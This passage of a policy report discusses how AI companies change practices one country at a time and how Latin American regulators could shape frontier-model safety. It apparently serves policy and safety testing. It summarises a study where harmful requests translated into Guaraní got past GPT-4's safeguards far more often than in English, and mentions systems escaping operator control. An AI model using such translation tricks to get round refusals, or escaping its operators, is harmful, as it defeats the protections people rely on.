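Companies have tended to change their practices one jurisdiction at a time, and Meta is the clearest example. Its 2024 agreement on AI training with the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, covered notices and objection forms for people in Brazil. Meta had also paused similar training in the EU that June, at the request of Ireland's regulator and before the ANPD's order. It did not pause training or offer a comparable form in the United States. World stopped paying for iris scans in Brazil in early 2025 but carried on in Colombia until the authorities there closed it down. X's filter on candidates' accounts during the 2026 campaign applied to Brazil's election and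 had an end date.

In mid-January 2026, X announced that its Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes for any user worldwide, and that it would block other ways of making such images in places where they are illegal. Neither change can be credited to Brazil, because the announcement came days before the ANPD's joint recommendation and after pressure from several other countries. The ANPD and its partners later found that the changes did not fully work.

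Some safeguards are used elsewhere before they reach Latin America. ElevenLabs blocked clones of leading candidates' voices for the 2024 US and British elections, then agreed on a list of forbidden voices with Brazil's electoral court in August 2026.

Companies can easily limit a notice, a payment or a feed setting to one country, because each is part of the service around the model. A change to the model's training is harder to limit. If Brazil persuaded a developer to train its chatbot to refuse requests in Portuguese slang for fake nudes, the developer would probably release the improved model everywhere. A regulator that wants influence abroad should therefore ask for better model behaviour where it can, even though a local notice is easier to verify.

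### Talks about the most advanced models

International talks about frontier models deal with dangers such as biological weapons developed with AI help, large cyberattacks and systems that escape their operators' control. Latin American governments have attended some of these talks but taken little part in the technical work. Brazil and Chile signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised such risks, at the first AI safety summit in November 2023. Six months later in Seoul, Chile and Mexico, but not Brazil, joined a ministerial statement that discussed thresholds for severe risk. No Latin American country was a founding member of the network of government AI safety institutes that began work in November 2024.

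No Latin American authority has a clear power to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before release, see the developer's own results, or require protection of the model's weights against theft. The duties in Brazil's Bill 2338 for models with systemic risk would fill part of this gap. Countries without developers also have a stake in these powers, because an attack planned using a model does the same damage to a hospital in Lima wherever the model was trained.

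A duty that copied the whole European regime would strain regulators that are already short of staff. A lighter duty would require developers to give Brazil's ANPD the safety documents they already write for the EU and California, and to report serious incidents to it when they report them to those authorities. Developers could hardly call this burdensome, but they might still withhold a model from a country that required it, as Meta did with its AI tools in 2024. That risk is a reason for several countries to adopt the requirement together.

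Latin America can bring to talks on global coordination its experience of dealing with harm after AI systems are released. Brazil's prosecutors can compel a company to produce technical data, and its electoral court can order an independent audit of a platform's compliance. These powers are useful for finding out why a safeguard failed, although prosecutors and the court have so far used them on deepfakes and personal data, not on dangerous capabilities.

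Latin America can also contribute safety tests in its own languages, which developers have reason to want. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and gave them to GPT-4. Requests in Guaraní, which millions of people speak in Paraguay and its neighbours, got past the model's safeguards about 16% of the time, against about 1% in English. Current models are much better at such languages, so the gap may have closed, but a government would have to rerun the tests to know. The institutions behind Latam-GPT, a regional language model that Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence coordinates, already collect local text and could build a shared set of test questions in Spanish, Portuguese, Guaraní and Quechua. Safety institutes elsewhere would probably use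 it.
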